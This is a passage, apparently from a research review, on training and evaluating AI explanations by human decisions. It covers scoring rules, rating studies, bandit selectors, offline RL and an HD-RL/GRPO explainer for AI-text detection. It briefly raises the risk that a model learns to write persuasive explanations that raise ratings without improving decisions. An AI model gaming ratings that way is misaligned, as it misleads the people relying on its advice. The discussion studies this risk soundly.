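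One disadvantage of the logarithmic score is its harshness. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that someone who gives zero probability to what actually happens scores minus infinity, so one careless answer can ruin an average. Shu and colleagues set a minimum reward for a similar reason, but they use the logarithm differently. Their readers make ordinary yes-or-no decisions, and the explainer's reward is based on the logarithm of the predicted chance that a reader decides correctly. This puts an especially heavy penalty on explanations that would mislead almost everyone.

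The proof that scoring rules encourage honest reports also assumes that readers care only about their expected score. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that scoring rules generally require people to be neutral about risk and to have no personal stake in the outcome. A clinician who fears blame for a missed tumour has such a stake and may overstate the probability as a precaution. Many people also have little practice expressing their beliefs as numbers.

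A more accurate belief has no practical value if it never changes a decision. Guo and colleagues show how to build a scoring rule from the decision. In one example, a biopsy is worth 1 point if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping the biopsy is worth a fixed amount in between. If that amount is 0.5, a biopsy is the better choice when the probability of disease is above 50%. The clinician states a probability and receives the points that the best decision for that probability would have earned. Going from 55% to 75% earns nothing extra, since both probabilities call for a biopsy. This score therefore leaves out some of what people learn from an explanation that the logarithmic score would measure, because it includes only changes in belief that affect what they should do.

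### Time spent

Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people took about four times as long over their final answer when they had a written explanation as when they had none. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. Their final answers were right 75.1% of the time when they took under two seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took over 20 seconds. People slow down on hard cases and when something surprises them, so the extra thought probably didn't cause the lower accuracy.

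The most persuasive explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* also slowed people down without making them more accurate. Timing started only once the whole text had appeared, so display time doesn't explain the delay. A reward for time spent would have favoured these explanations.

If two explanations lead to equally good decisions, the one that takes people less time is better. But very short times can suggest that people aren't reading the explanations. To test whether people were reading, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation didn't follow the instruction.

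### Success on later cases

If an explanation teaches people something, they should do better on new cases without the AI's help. An AI can't easily raise their scores on such a test through persuasion, because the test contains no advice to follow. But the test measures teaching rather than team performance. Pointing out a hairline fracture can help a clinician diagnose the current patient correctly without making them better at reading the next scan, so a reward based only on later cases would undervalue that explanation.

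Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used later cases to test whether people can recognize an empty explanation. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security pensions. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answer after each. One group of 63 got nothing else. A second group also got actionable explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. The third got placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain no new information, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run.

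Everyone then faced ten new scenarios without explanations. The actionable group's choices were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebic group and 2.87 years for the group that had never received explanations. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group that had never received explanations was less clear. The difference was significant for the bonuses people earned (p = 0.036) but not for their errors (p = 0.073).

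Satisfaction with the AI differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale between the two groups that received explanations. A reward based on this rating would have been about the same for both kinds of explanation.

### When ratings mislead

Ratings are attractive because they don't require known answers or thousands of decisions, but they are informative only if people can tell which explanations help them. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Sixty-five people looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, using a different kind of explanation for each half of the questions. One kind listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized, and the other showed four photographs of meals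 the AI had identified as similar.

Most people preferred the ingredient lists (63%), found them more helpful (68%) and had more trust in the AI that provided them (65%). But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the photographs. In one example, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and photographs of four similar meals made the error easy to spot.

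People did slightly better with the lists when the AI was right (81% against 78%, which may be chance), and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two formats. So the experiment shows that people didn't favour the format that helped them catch errors, but not that they preferred explanations that made them worse at the task as a whole. With this little data, it would also have been hard to separate the two formats by rewarding correct decisions.

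People's preferences also depended on the task. When Buçinca and colleagues asked another 183 people to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, 62% preferred the photographs. People predicted correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Researchers often use this prediction task as a stand-in for real decisions, but here it would have misled them about both which explanations people prefer and which ones help.

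How predictable an AI feels can also differ from how well people predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a system would classify the mood of restaurant reviews. Heatmaps made the system feel more predictable than bar charts with the same information did, but the format didn't significantly affect how well people predicted its answers. People who trusted the system more tended to predict it less accurately.

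*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) kept the explanation the same and changed only how people reached it. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The study tried to make the others think by having them decide first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

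When the AI was wrong, people who faced an obstacle before seeing its advice followed that advice to the wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice at once. They also found the right ingredient more often, 27% of the time compared with 8%, but people without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions. Across all questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, the obstacles made no significant difference to performance.

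People rated the designs with obstacles as more complex. They also gave these designs lower scores for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but those differences were small and not statistically significant. People who gave higher scores for trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong, which is stronger evidence against using these ratings as a reward. This is a correlation between people, so it doesn't prove that making a system more likeable makes its users less careful.

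Ratings can also be high when an explanation has no effect on decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but they accepted no more of the AI's advice and were no more confident in their decisions.

### When ratings track performance

In another experiment, higher ratings went with better performance. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied directions for finding treasure on a map. Fifty people each saw 24 complete maps and wrote a message for each one to guide a partner who could see only the area nearby. A language model turned each message into a plan, and a simulated traveller followed it. The researchers scored the messages on how reliably and directly the traveller reached the treasure, then picked a good, a medium and a bad one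 for each map.

Fifty new people rated how helpful these messages were, and another 150 used them to find the treasure. The ratings followed the expected order, with large gaps between good, medium and bad messages, and the path lengths followed the same order. People with a message took paths about 7.7 steps shorter on average than people without one. Among people with messages, each improvement in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, shortened the path by about another 3.7 steps.

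The raters also seem to have valued the content that helped performance. On average, they rated messages that gave only the treasure's location 25 and messages that gave only directions to it 62. People whose messages described what to do needed about 25 steps, compared with 34 for people whose messages didn't.

Both parts of the experiment produced 3,600 observations, but the raters spent about 19 hours in total and the treasure hunters about 34 hours on their journeys. The differences between the ratings were so clear that fewer ratings would be enough, which would save even more time.

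Ratings most likely worked here, and not in the other experiments, because the raters could see the whole map. They knew where the treasure was and could trace the directions to see whether they led there. The people judging meals had no such check, and an ingredient list can look sensible even when the AI has misidentified the food.

The messages also came from people who knew the answer and were trying to help. Some were vague or confusing, but none defended a wrong AI recommendation. In the two meal experiments, most of the harm came from people accepting wrong advice, and trust ratings are likely to rise with that acceptance. The risk could be greater once a model learns to write whatever raises its ratings.

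The wording of the question may also matter. Zhou and colleagues asked how helpful a message was for finding the treasure, which is close to the outcome they measured. Asking people whether they trust an AI or would like to use it often is further from the quality of a decision. The pension experiment offers some support for this. People who said the explanations had helped them understand made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), while satisfaction with the AI was almost unrelated to errors (−0.07). But they answered these questions after seeing their test results, so they may have been rating their own performance. A specific question isn't enough on its own, since most people in the 2020 meal experiment called the ingredient lists more helpful.

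Zhou and colleagues also chose messages that differed widely in quality. Telling clear directions from useless ones is easier than choosing between two plausible explanations of a scan, and a training algorithm often has to make the finer comparison. The experiments differ in all these respects, so we can't tell from them which matters most. Asking a new group to rate the same treasure messages without the map would test the first explanation directly. If their ratings no longer matched the length of people's journeys, ratings would be a safe source of reward mainly where the raters already know the answer.

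## How can a system learn from users' decisions which explanation to show?

The simplest way to train an explainer on people's decisions is to learn which ready-made explanations to show. Existing methods supply the highlights, evidence or hints, and a model called a selector picks among them for each person and case. Its reward is the quality of the person's decision. This is much easier than training a language model to write new explanations, because the selector only has to compare a short list of options. But the selector can't do better than the best option on the list.

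### Selecting explanations in a quiz game

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, tried this with Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players race to answer questions. Each question gives four or five clues, from hardest to easiest, revealed one word at a time. A player can buzz in at any point but gets only one attempt per question. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so players have to work out the answer and judge how likely they are to be right.

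An AI guesser reads the same words and updates its guess after every four. Players always see its best guess, and four kinds of explanation can appear alongside it:

- Alternatives are the guesser's top five answers, with its confidence in each.
- Evidence consists of the four questions in the guesser's training data that most resemble the current one.
- Highlights mark the words in the question that most influenced the guess. They can also mark the same words in the evidence.
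- Autopilot turns the guess red when it recommends buzzing. It does so when the guesser's confidence in its top answer exceeds its confidence in the runner-up by more than 0.05.

Highlights on the evidence can't appear when the evidence is hidden, so there are five ways to combine highlights and evidence. Alternatives and autopilot can each be on or off, which gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 configurations. The selector picks one at the start of each question and keeps it until the question ends.

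The reward is a score called expected wins, which estimates the chance that an answer would have beaten an opponent. A correct answer halfway through the question earns 0.3, while a correct answer at the very end earns 0.05 because an opponent would probably have buzzed first. These weights come from records of earlier games. This is a decision reward because it depends on what the player answered and when, not on what the player thought of the explanations.

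The selector predicts each configuration's score from features of the guesser, the player and the explanations. These features include the guesser's confidence and how it has changed, the player's accuracy and usual buzzing point, and the share of words that the highlights cover. The selector also uses a numerical representation of the question from BERT, a language model.

### Trying new options and repeating good ones

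The selector only gets the player's result for the configuration it showed. If a player answers correctly with highlights, that result doesn't show how they would have done with evidence. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best-paying slot machine while playing. If the selector always repeats the option with the best record, it can get stuck on one that did well early by luck, but if it experiments constantly, it wastes questions on poor options.

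Feng and Boyd-Graber used an algorithm called LinUCB to balance the two. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced it for choosing stories on Yahoo's front page. For each option a, LinUCB calculates

score(a) = xᵀθₐ + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

and shows the option with the highest score. Here x is the list of features for the current person and case, and θₐ holds a weight for each feature, so xᵀθₐ is the predicted reward. Aₐ is a matrix that summarizes the cases in which the algorithm has already shown option a. The square root is large when few of those cases resemble the current one, so it measures how uncertain the prediction is. The constant α sets how much that uncertainty counts in an option's favour.

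After the person decides, the algorithm receives the reward r. It adds xxᵀ to Aₐ and rx to a running total bₐ, then recalculates the weights as θₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ. Each new result changes the predicted reward and shrinks the bonus for uncertainty.

The balance is easier to see without any features. If the algorithm has shown an option n times, the score reduces to

score = total reward / (n + 1) + α / √(n + 1)

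Suppose that α is 0.5, and that highlights have earned a total reward of 5.0 over 24 questions while evidence has earned 0.6 over three. Highlights score 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and evidence scores 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. The algorithm shows evidence, even though its predicted reward is lower, because that prediction is based on only three questions and is less certain. If evidence earns nothing the next three times, its score falls to 0.34, then 0.30 (still just above highlights) and then 0.27, and the algorithm goes back to highlights.

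Li and colleagues used clicks as the reward for their algorithm, LinUCB. On 33 million recorded events, it got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the features of readers and articles. A click shows interest in a story rather than a better decision, but the algorithm works the same way with either reward. A system that selects explanations in Quizbowl has far less data. If it tried all 20 configurations equally often, it would try each one only three times in 60 questions.

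### Results from forty players

Feng and Boyd-Graber ran two experiments. In one, 20 crowdworkers each answered 60 questions alone. In the other, 20 trivia enthusiasts played 144 new questions live against each other. Some players had selected explanations, while others had all the explanations, only the autopilot, or a random configuration for each question, and some crowdworkers had none. The researchers also tested the autopilot without a person.

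In both experiments, the human-AI teams that received selected explanations had the highest average score. Experts with selected explanations beat both the AI playing alone and experts who saw all the explanations. Crowdworkers without explanations did much worse than the AI. Those with selected explanations roughly matched it, and did only slightly better than those who saw all the explanations.

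Players who saw only the autopilot scored below the AI in both experiments. They would have matched it by buzzing whenever the guess turned red and giving that guess, so they can't have followed it blindly. But no group of experts played without the guesser, so we don't know whether the best team outscored unaided experts, as complementarity requires.

In the experts' tournament, the selector at first showed alternatives most often, perhaps because they are the easiest to understand. After about 60 questions, it settled on showing question highlights most often, followed by evidence and then alternatives, which matches their order of effectiveness in an earlier study by the same two researchers. The crowdworkers' game ended at 60 questions, which may be why selection helped them so little.

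These experiments can establish very little about the size of the benefit, or even whether there is one. Feng and Boyd-Graber report the results as curves without significance tests. An even split would give five groups of four crowdworkers and four groups of five experts, so one strong player could raise a whole group's results. Five experts make 720 decisions, but if the correlation between one person's decisions (ρ) is 0.1, the correction factor is 1 + 143 × 0.1 = 15.3, and the 720 carry about as much information as 47 independent decisions. With 47 per group, a study could reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 85%, but not one much smaller.

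Feng and Boyd-Graber point out that the gap between showing selected explanations and showing all of them grew as the game went on. This is weak evidence of learning because they plotted cumulative scores, and a small advantage on every question would also widen the gap in total score.

The experiments also lack a group that always saw the best fixed configuration, such as question highlights alone. Showing everything may overload people, so the selector could outperform it by finding one good configuration for everyone, without adapting to the player or question.

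### Is it worth choosing for each person?

A much larger project in online tutoring made that comparison. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) studied school science courses in which a student who answers a question wrongly gets help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or a definition, and then tries again. Experts had written several options for most questions. The researchers first showed these at random, then used the results to find the best option for each question.

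On one biology question about proteins that attach to one side of a membrane, 31% of students got the second attempt right with no help. A hint that "mono-" means single raised this to 69%, and a paragraph from the lesson raised it to 77%. A hint about the word "integral" lowered it to 26%. Experts had written all three. Many other pieces of help were also no better than giving no help, so removing bad options can be valuable.

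Across 1,336 biology questions, Schmucker and colleagues estimated that students would succeed on their second attempt 66.4% of the time with the learned choices of help, compared with 55.1% with random help. A live test in 166,000 practice sessions confirmed that the learned choices significantly improved students' results.

The researchers then tested whether choosing help for each student, based on features such as ability and response time, would work better. The effects of some kinds of help varied between students, but often too little for individual choices to improve significantly on giving everyone the same option. Choosing for each person helps only if the best option differs between them. A hint that helps strong students a lot and weak students a little can still be the best hint for both.

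The project also shows that noise in a reward limits what a selector can learn. The researchers wanted the reward to reflect students' performance over the whole session as well as on the second attempt. Even with at least 100 results for every option, they found significant differences between options in session performance on only 11% of questions, compared with 70.5% for the second attempt. Their algorithm therefore uses the combined reward only where the data clearly favour a different option, and otherwise uses the second attempt alone.

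This substitute usually worked, since help that improved the second attempt tended to improve performance across the session too. But the two goals conflicted on the 178 biology questions where session performance clearly depended on the help. On these questions, rewarding success on the second attempt gave a 67.2% success rate on that attempt and an average ability score of 0.25 for the session. When ability was rewarded instead, the success rate was lower, at 60.6%, but the ability score was higher, at 0.33.

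Students in these courses don't have to decide whether to trust an AI's answer, so the results don't measure how a selector would affect overreliance. People may also differ more in how they use advice than in how they use a biology hint. Still, a personalized selector should have to beat the best single choice for everyone, which is harder to beat than random choice or showing everything.

### Choosing a model that people can follow

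The same kind of search can choose the AI model instead of the explanation. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) looked for accurate models that people could follow quickly. For each dataset, they trained 500 accurate decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions. The researchers showed people a tree and a case and timed how long they took to work out the tree's prediction.

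Testing every tree on people would have cost too much. Lage and colleagues therefore estimated the response time for untested trees from the times for similar ones, and next tested the tree with the lowest value of

estimated time − κ × uncertainty

This is the same optimism as in LinUCB, with a minus sign because less time is better. Over ten rounds, response times fell on both datasets the researchers tested with people. The search settled on trees with few branching points and short paths for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and on trees that used few facts about the person for predicting whether someone earned over $50,000. A designer who had picked one definition of simplicity beforehand might have missed the better tree on one of the tasks.

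The participants were machine learning researchers, and each took every quiz in a search. In a pilot with crowdworkers, people differed so much that the search wasn't worth the cost. The 2020 meal experiment also showed that predicting a model's answer is a poor stand-in for making a good decision. Lage and colleagues note that a measure of joint decision-making could replace response time in their method, but they didn't test one.

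### Learning when to offer help

A bandit that learns during use will show some people poor explanations while it experiments. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning from decisions that researchers have already recorded. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used it in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* to choose among four forms of assistance: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

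In their experiments, people chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. For example, pilates is a better choice than running for someone who wants to become more flexible. The researchers collected data from 142 people, who each made 24 decisions with randomly assigned assistance and answered nine more questions without assistance.

They sorted the decisions into 64 situations, according to the topic, what the person seemed to know, whether the AI was right, and whether the person scored high or low on need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking hard). An algorithm called Q-learning then estimated the value Q(s, a) of giving assistance a in situation s. It went through the recorded decisions repeatedly and updated each value:

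Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The brackets contain the difference between the current estimate and a better-informed one, and η sets how far to move towards it. The better-informed estimate is the reward r plus the value of the best assistance in the next situation s′, which γ discounts. The reward combined two goals:

r = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without help

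To maximize accuracy, Buçinca and colleagues set both λ and γ to 0. The algorithm then ignores future rewards and estimates how often people in each situation decide correctly with each form of help. There were about 13 decisions for each of the 256 combinations. To maximize learning, the researchers set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99.

They tested the results on 316 people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people assisted by the accuracy policy made significantly more correct decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, they also did better than people who always saw only an explanation or who got random assistance. One group in each experiment outperformed the AI. In the smaller experiment, people with a high need for cognition were correct 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI. In the larger, people with a low need for cognition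 were correct 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

These gains depended on giving the policy information that a real system wouldn't have, namely whether the AI was right. The policy mostly showed the recommendation or explanation when the AI was right and withheld help when it was wrong. Because each question had only two possible answers, a system with this information could answer every question correctly without a person. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. A real system would have to rely on the AI's confidence, so it would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice. The experiments show that withholding advice at the right time helps, but they don't show that a real system could learn when to withhold it.

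The policy also learned to adapt to people's need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the policy often gave people with a low need the button instead of no help. This worked because they pressed it only 21% of the time in the recorded data, compared with 52% for people with a high need.

Learning was harder to improve. People learned more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy only in the smaller experiment, and only if they had a low need for cognition. In the larger experiment, people in that group learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. Rewarding a system for how much people learn can therefore lead it to choose explanations that make their immediate decisions worse.

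Newer systems also learn to switch between kinds of help. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes a policy that does nothing, suggests an action or reminds the user of something, depending on its estimate of the user's mental limits. Fixed rules determine the hint's content, and the reward includes a penalty for intervening. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) switches between two AI models, one aligned with the person and one that complements them. It reports team accuracy up to 9% higher than with a standard AI, even though each of the two models is less accurate than the standard one. That system changes the advice itself, so we can't infer from its gain how much choosing explanations can achieve.

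### Teaching people when to trust the AI

A system can also use people's past decisions to learn where they misuse the AI, then warn new users before they start. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* for the task of finding traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads.

They first recorded how 25 people answered without the AI and when they used its answer. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar photographs in which a simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would correct people's habits. It favoured groups with a large gain:

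gain = errors under people's current habits − errors under the rule

A language model described each group in words. The algorithm then looked for photographs outside the group that matched the description and photographs inside the group that didn't, and the language model used them to revise the description. One resulting rule might be to ignore the AI on highways at night.

New users learned the rules through short lessons. In each lesson they judged a photograph, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the rule with more examples. All participants, including those who got no lessons, received basic facts about the AI, such as its average accuracy. The researchers repeated the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions and advice from GPT-3.5, a language model.

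| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with rules shown during the task | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, no lessons, with rules shown during the task | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points (the paper's introduction says 5.2%), and the difference was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042). The team also averaged higher than the person or the AI alone, though the researchers didn't test those differences.

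It is less clear that the rules themselves produced the improvement. Another group had simpler lessons, which gave practice and feedback on examples from a different algorithm but no written rules. This group scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues argue that familiarity with the task can't explain the whole effect, because this group didn't score significantly higher than people without lessons. But scores after the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so practice and feedback may account for much of the gain.

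Showing the relevant rule beside each photograph didn't significantly help, with or without lessons. On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference, and showing rules without lessons seemed to make people do worse, although that drop wasn't significant after correction.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons failed on the exam questions partly because the AI was so much better than the people. When a person is right only about half the time, following a rule to ignore the AI means relying on their own answers, which are often wrong. GPT-3.5's explanations also often included a statement that it couldn't determine the answer, so people could see when to be careful without learning a rule.

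## How can a language model be trained on a model of its readers' decisions?

Unlike a selector, which can only choose among existing explanations, a language model can write new ones. Nobody has read these yet, so there are no reader decisions to use as a reward, and testing them all on people would take too long. Training on 1,130 texts, with eight explanations per text and three passes through the data, produces about 27,000 explanations. Testing each one on four people would require over 100,000 decisions.

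A human response model is fitted to decisions that people have already made. It can estimate how people would react to an explanation that nobody has read, and training can use this estimate as a decision reward. This removes most of the need to collect new decisions during training.

### Choosing text with a response model

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a response model to choose among prewritten texts. People predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with advice from an AI that was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a comment on each fact in the person's profile, such as that ten years of education made a high income less likely. Every comment supported the AI's prediction. Seeing all the comments, or seeing them one at a time in random order, didn't significantly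 improve people's accuracy.

The researchers then fitted a response model to the decisions of people who had seen the comments in random order. The model estimates which way the reader is leaning, updates that estimate after each comment, and predicts the final decision. Its predictions were correct for 74% of decisions on the income task and 71% on the reoffending task. A selector used these predictions to show the comment most likely to lead to a good decision, and stopped when no remaining comment would help. Nobody knows the right answer when a real person needs advice, so the selector aimed for a best guess that combined the AI's prediction with an estimate of what the person would have decided alone.

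In Li and colleagues' test with 844 new people, those who saw the selected comments followed wrong predictions significantly less often than every other group with AI advice. On the income task, they were also significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's prediction, but on the reoffending task the gain was not significant. The selector also showed fewer comments, about three per case instead of five on the income task. When the researchers limited the other groups to the same number, the selected comments still produced better decisions, so the choice of comments mattered as well as the number.

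But all the comments argued for the AI's prediction. When that prediction was probably wrong, the selector could only show fewer comments or pick unconvincing ones. A model that writes its own explanations can point out evidence for or against the prediction.

### Collecting decisions for HD-RL

Shu and colleagues trained a language model this way with a method called HD-RL, where HD stands for human decisions and RL for reinforcement learning. Their readers judged whether a short social-media post came from a person or an AI. Most people are bad at this. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people were right 50–52% of the time, and others in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. But *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that these frequent users were highly accurate, while non-experts did about as well as chance. The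 task therefore leaves plenty of room for improvement, and researchers know the correct answer for every text.

The human texts were English Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words, written before the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 summarized each post and wrote a new one of about the same length from the summary. Shu and colleagues instructed it to sound like a real Reddit user and to avoid giveaways such as emojis, bullet points and lists of three. This produced 2,260 pairs of texts. They used 60% of the pairs to collect human decisions, 25% to train the explainer and 15% for the final trial. They kept both texts of a pair in the same set, so the explainer couldn't be tested on a rewrite of a post it had trained on.

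Each explanation was a list of two to six cues, such as "Look for em dashes". The cues could quote the text but never stated who wrote it. The researchers wanted readers to check the text for each feature instead of adopting the AI's conclusion. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1) each wrote a list for every text, and the researchers kept the two lists that differed most.

The 2,452 volunteers learned after each decision whether they were right. They were right in 51.3% of their 21,263 decisions. They recognized 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI texts, so they answered "human" almost equally often for both.

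Accuracy on each kind of text also varied with the model that wrote the cues. With GPT-5.4's cues, people recognized 66% of human texts and 37% of AI texts. With Gemini's, they recognized 56% and 47%. The average is about the same, so switching models changed how often people answered "human" but hardly changed how well they told the two kinds of text apart.

The wording of the cues seems to have mattered more. Shu and colleagues searched the lists for words that suggest a human author, such as "typo" and "awkward", and words that suggest an AI, such as "polished" and "structured". On AI texts, people were right 65.3% of the time when the cues suggested an AI and 37.3% when they suggested a person. A response model can learn this kind of pattern, even though the comparison doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference. Texts that look more like AI writing may both attract cues that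 suggest an AI and be easier to recognize.

### Building the response model

The response model starts from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight language model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers gave Qwen a text and its cues and asked who wrote the text. They used the 5,120 numbers that represent the prompt in Qwen's final layer, not its answer. Five small neural networks, trained from different random starts, each convert these numbers into a probability that a human reader will answer "AI", and the response model averages the five probabilities.

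Qwen is frozen, meaning its parameters don't change while the small networks learn. Shu and colleagues thought that training a whole language model on only 21,000 decisions would risk overfitting, where a model memorizes its data instead of learning patterns that carry over to new cases. Other research supports using a model's internal numbers. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang used them to predict the opinions of 22 demographic groups. These predictions matched people's answers 52–66% better than the models' own outputs did. The results were competitive with fine-tuning and took far less computation.

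On held-out texts, the response model predicted 71.0% of decisions correctly, compared with 60.8% for a version given the text without the cues. The explainer is trained by comparing several explanations of the same text, so the response model's predictions must depend on the cues. Otherwise, all the explanations would get the same score and the explainer would learn nothing.

Shu and colleagues also compare the 71.0% with a ceiling of 72.9%, the score from always predicting the most common response to each pair of text and explanation. This ceiling is too high because they found the most common responses from the same decisions they used to score them. Suppose four readers judge each pair, and each decides by tossing a coin. The most common answer in each group of four will match 69% of the individual decisions on average, although nobody could predict new coin tosses more than half the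 time.

With four decisions per pair, an apparent ceiling of 72.9% implies a true ceiling of at most about 67%, so a score of 71.0% on new texts is surprisingly high. Some pairs may have received many more decisions than the average of 3.9, or the score may measure something easier than predicting one reader's decision, such as predicting the majority answer. The comparison with the text-only version is more informative if both versions were scored on the same test.

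### The reward

For each new explanation, the response model gives a probability q that a reader will decide correctly. HD-RL converts it into a reward r:

r = max(1 + ln q, −5)

| Predicted chance of a correct decision (q) | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | −1.30 |

Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.59 to the reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.61. The minimum of −5 applies only when q is below about 0.0025.

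The logarithm doesn't change which explanation scores best for a single text, but across many texts it can give a higher score to a style of explanation that produces fewer correct decisions. The table compares a steady style, which gives readers the same chance of deciding correctly on every text, with an uneven style, which helps a lot on half the texts and misleads readers on the other half.

| Style | q on half the texts | q on the other half | Average accuracy | Average reward |
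|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.55 | 0.55 | 55% | 0.40 |
| Uneven | 0.90 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.35 |

The uneven style leads to more correct decisions but earns a lower reward, because the logarithm penalizes the 0.30 heavily. A designer might accept fewer correct decisions to protect readers from badly misleading explanations. But if the goal is accuracy, q itself would be the natural reward. Shu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work compare the two rewards.

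### Training with GRPO

The explainer is another copy of Qwen 3.6. Shu and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model to solve mathematics problems. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The explainer reads a text and writes eight lists of cues.
2. The response model predicts how likely readers are to decide correctly with each list, and the formula above turns each prediction into a reward.
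3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each list's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result is the list's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the explainer so that it becomes more likely to write lists with a positive advantage and less likely to write lists with a negative one.

The explainer sees only the text, not the correct answer, which is used to calculate the reward. To earn high rewards, the explainer therefore has to work out who probably wrote the text and find cues that lead readers to the same conclusion.

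This example uses a group of three lists to keep the arithmetic short.

| q | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if q itself were the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.30 | −1.37 | −1.22 |

With the logarithm, the worst list's very low reward pulls down the group's average, so the middle list has a positive advantage. Training will make the middle list more likely even though its readers would do no better than chance.

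An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this saves memory but usually requires more outputs per prompt. Both algorithms limit how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of a word, which keeps a group that scored well by chance from changing the explainer too much.

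Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it largely removes the logarithm's preference for the steady style, but it also fails to reward the uneven style for its higher average accuracy. Suppose four of the eight lists for each text are in the steady style and four are in the uneven style. On a text where the uneven lists score 0.90 and the steady ones 0.55, each uneven list has an advantage of +1 and each steady list −1. On a text where the uneven lists score 0.30, the signs reverse. Over equal numbers of both kinds of text, the advantages cancel out, whether the reward is q or its logarithm.

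The same division can magnify noise. If four lists have a predicted accuracy of 0.60 and four have 0.61, their advantages are again −1 and +1, just as they would be for predictions of 0.30 and 0.90. A difference of one percentage point is well within the error of any model fitted to four decisions per explanation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this problem in models trained on mathematics, where the division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always answers correctly or almost always answers incorrectly. The paper's modified version of GRPO omits the division.

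### Penalties for drift and length

The full training objective subtracts two penalties from the reward:

objective = average of [ r − 0.04 × drift − 0.001 × length ]

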